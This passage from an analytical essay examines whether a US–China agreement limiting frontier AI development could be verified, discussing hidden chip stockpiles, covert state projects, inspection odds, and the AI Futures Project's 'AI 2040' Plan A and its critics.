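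Scher cites an analysis of the technical advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers produced about half of those advances with less computing capacity than eight H100s. He calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters. It is also smaller than the MIRI draft's allowance for unmonitored chips, so researchers could do much of this banned work without hiding their hardware.

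Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a hidden institute would eventually need many more chips to find out which ones work, and that would make it easier to detect. It might collect promising methods for years, but to build a powerful system with them, it would have to use a larger site or wait for the agreement to collapse.

AI may make this gap worse. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a secret project will need fewer people, so there will be fewer potential informants. Software is also much easier to copy and hide than a team of scientists. But governments could monitor AI systems more closely than they could ethically monitor people.

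Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut worldwide effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but he calls the figure speculative. It is also weak evidence about a covert state project. Fear of prison may deter a company or a professor, but it would be less likely to deter staff at a state laboratory who were following government orders.

Chips made before an agreement are another problem. Scher and Thiergart's approach depends on locating all the chips at one point in time and monitoring them from then on. If the first count misses some, even good monitoring may not reveal them later. China could set chips aside before signing without breaking any promise, and would start cheating when it left them out of its declaration. An agreement that begins soon has fewer existing chips to trace, which is an argument against McGuire's advice to wait until the American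 lead is larger.

"Impossible to verify" therefore fairly describes a ban on small-scale research, and it may fairly describe any strict limit if China refuses inspectors. It is too strong for a limit on large training runs with inspectors in the data centres and factories. McGuire is right that the United States couldn't verify such an agreement this year, because no such inspection arrangement exists and most of the better tools aren't ready. But many arms limits also couldn't be verified until governments agreed on inspections.

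### AI 2040 and its hidden chips

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, contains the most detailed public attempt to work out a hidden project's chances. The AI Futures Project is an American forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The scenario describes what the group recommends, not what it predicts. In the main version, Plan A, the United States and China jointly control AI development and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group assumes that American leaders choose wisely, but lets China cheat if it has a reason to.

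Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario in which the two governments would send inspectors to the chip factories, trace existing chips through customer records, and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, contributed to the scenario and supports it. The group behind the scenario estimates that the governments could find about 98.5% of existing chips. In a separate summary, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

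Plan A then assumes the worst case, in which China has hidden the remaining 1.5% and is using it to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The group calculates that this project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The plan is meant to finish within that time, after AI systems about as capable as the best human experts have helped researchers learn to build superintelligence safely.

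A hidden project would be slow because it would have little compute. *Additional research for Plan A* explains that new algorithms would spread to a covert project but new chips would not. Plan A therefore lets the world's legal compute grow and tries to hold back better algorithms. A project with 1% of the world's compute would need a century to do as much computing as the world does in a year, although it could concentrate on a single goal while most other chips served ordinary users.

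Inspectors are also more likely to find a project the longer it runs. If they had an independent 20% chance of finding it each year, their chance would be 49% within three years and 89% within ten. Even at 10% a year, it would be 65% within ten years. An agreement that slows a hidden project therefore also makes it more likely that inspectors find it before it finishes.

#### How solid are the estimates?

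The group calls its work on covert projects its current best guess, says its members had different intuitions, and acknowledges "substantial uncertainty". The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. Alexander applies the 1.5% to each country's own chips, but a reader of *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute, starting a year before the deal, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. If China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States, 1.4% of the world's total would be more than a tenth of China's chips.

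The reader gives the median, before allowing for the chance of detection, as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, fifteen times our example. A project of this size would draw about 2,100 MW if it used H100s, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Chips made in 2030 would use less power for the same work, but the project would still be far harder to conceal than a few thousand chips in a military institute.

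According to a passage that a reader quotes on its blog, the AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project would both stay hidden and progress fast enough at less than 10%, and concludes that cheating would not be worth trying. That doesn't follow from the probability alone, because it also depends on how much China would gain or lose. Suppose the chance of success is 10%, the chance of detection is 70%, and China would lose 70 if caught. The expected loss is 49. If winning is worth 300, the expected gain is only 30, and cheating is a bad bet. If winning is worth 1,000, the expected gain is 100, and China should try it. People who think superintelligence would decide the future of the world can't easily assume that winning is worth little.

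The same reader objects that China would benefit from a covert project whatever happened, because the agreement would slow down the United States. The slowdown is a good reason for China to sign but not to cheat, since China would get the same benefit by complying. If the Americans discovered the project and resumed their own work, China would probably lose that benefit.

#### Critics of the plan

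Better algorithms are a more serious threat to Plan A. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic expects researchers to find a way to train superhuman AI on modest hardware and argues that the plan does too little to stop them. A defender of the plan calls this criticism overstated because the plan includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. Another participant thinks about 90% of such progress depends on large amounts of compute, which, if right, would make small laboratories less dangerous than the critic fears.

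The critic would rather restrict the sharing of AI research and place Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. Someone else pointed out that both governments would then learn of an extremely efficient method as soon as anyone discovered it, and each could use it without the other knowing. Inspections would no longer protect the agreement, which would survive only if both governments were too afraid of superintelligence to run it even in secret, as they might be in a trust dilemma.

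Alexander accepts that this kind of agreement can't last forever. He writes that once a university-sized computer can train a dangerous AI, two governments that distrust each other can no longer make a deal, because either could be hiding a few such machines. The group is also much more worried about covert projects if Plan A starts late, when AI systems have already taken over much of AI research.

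The plan's large stock of lawful chips is itself a danger, because both countries could quickly switch the chips to the forbidden work if the agreement collapsed. Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, compares the stock to "dry tinder". An agreement that limited the number of chips would avoid this danger and might be easier to enforce.

But each hidden chip would matter more if there were fewer lawful chips. A hidden project with 100,000 H100s would compete under Plan A against a world whose computing power kept growing, while under a complete halt it might be the only project making progress. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* warns that no pause can stop every covert project, and that the risk of one succeeding grows the longer the pause lasts. Under the MIRI draft, which could last for decades, verification would therefore need to detect much smaller sites than under Plan A, and do so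 for much longer.
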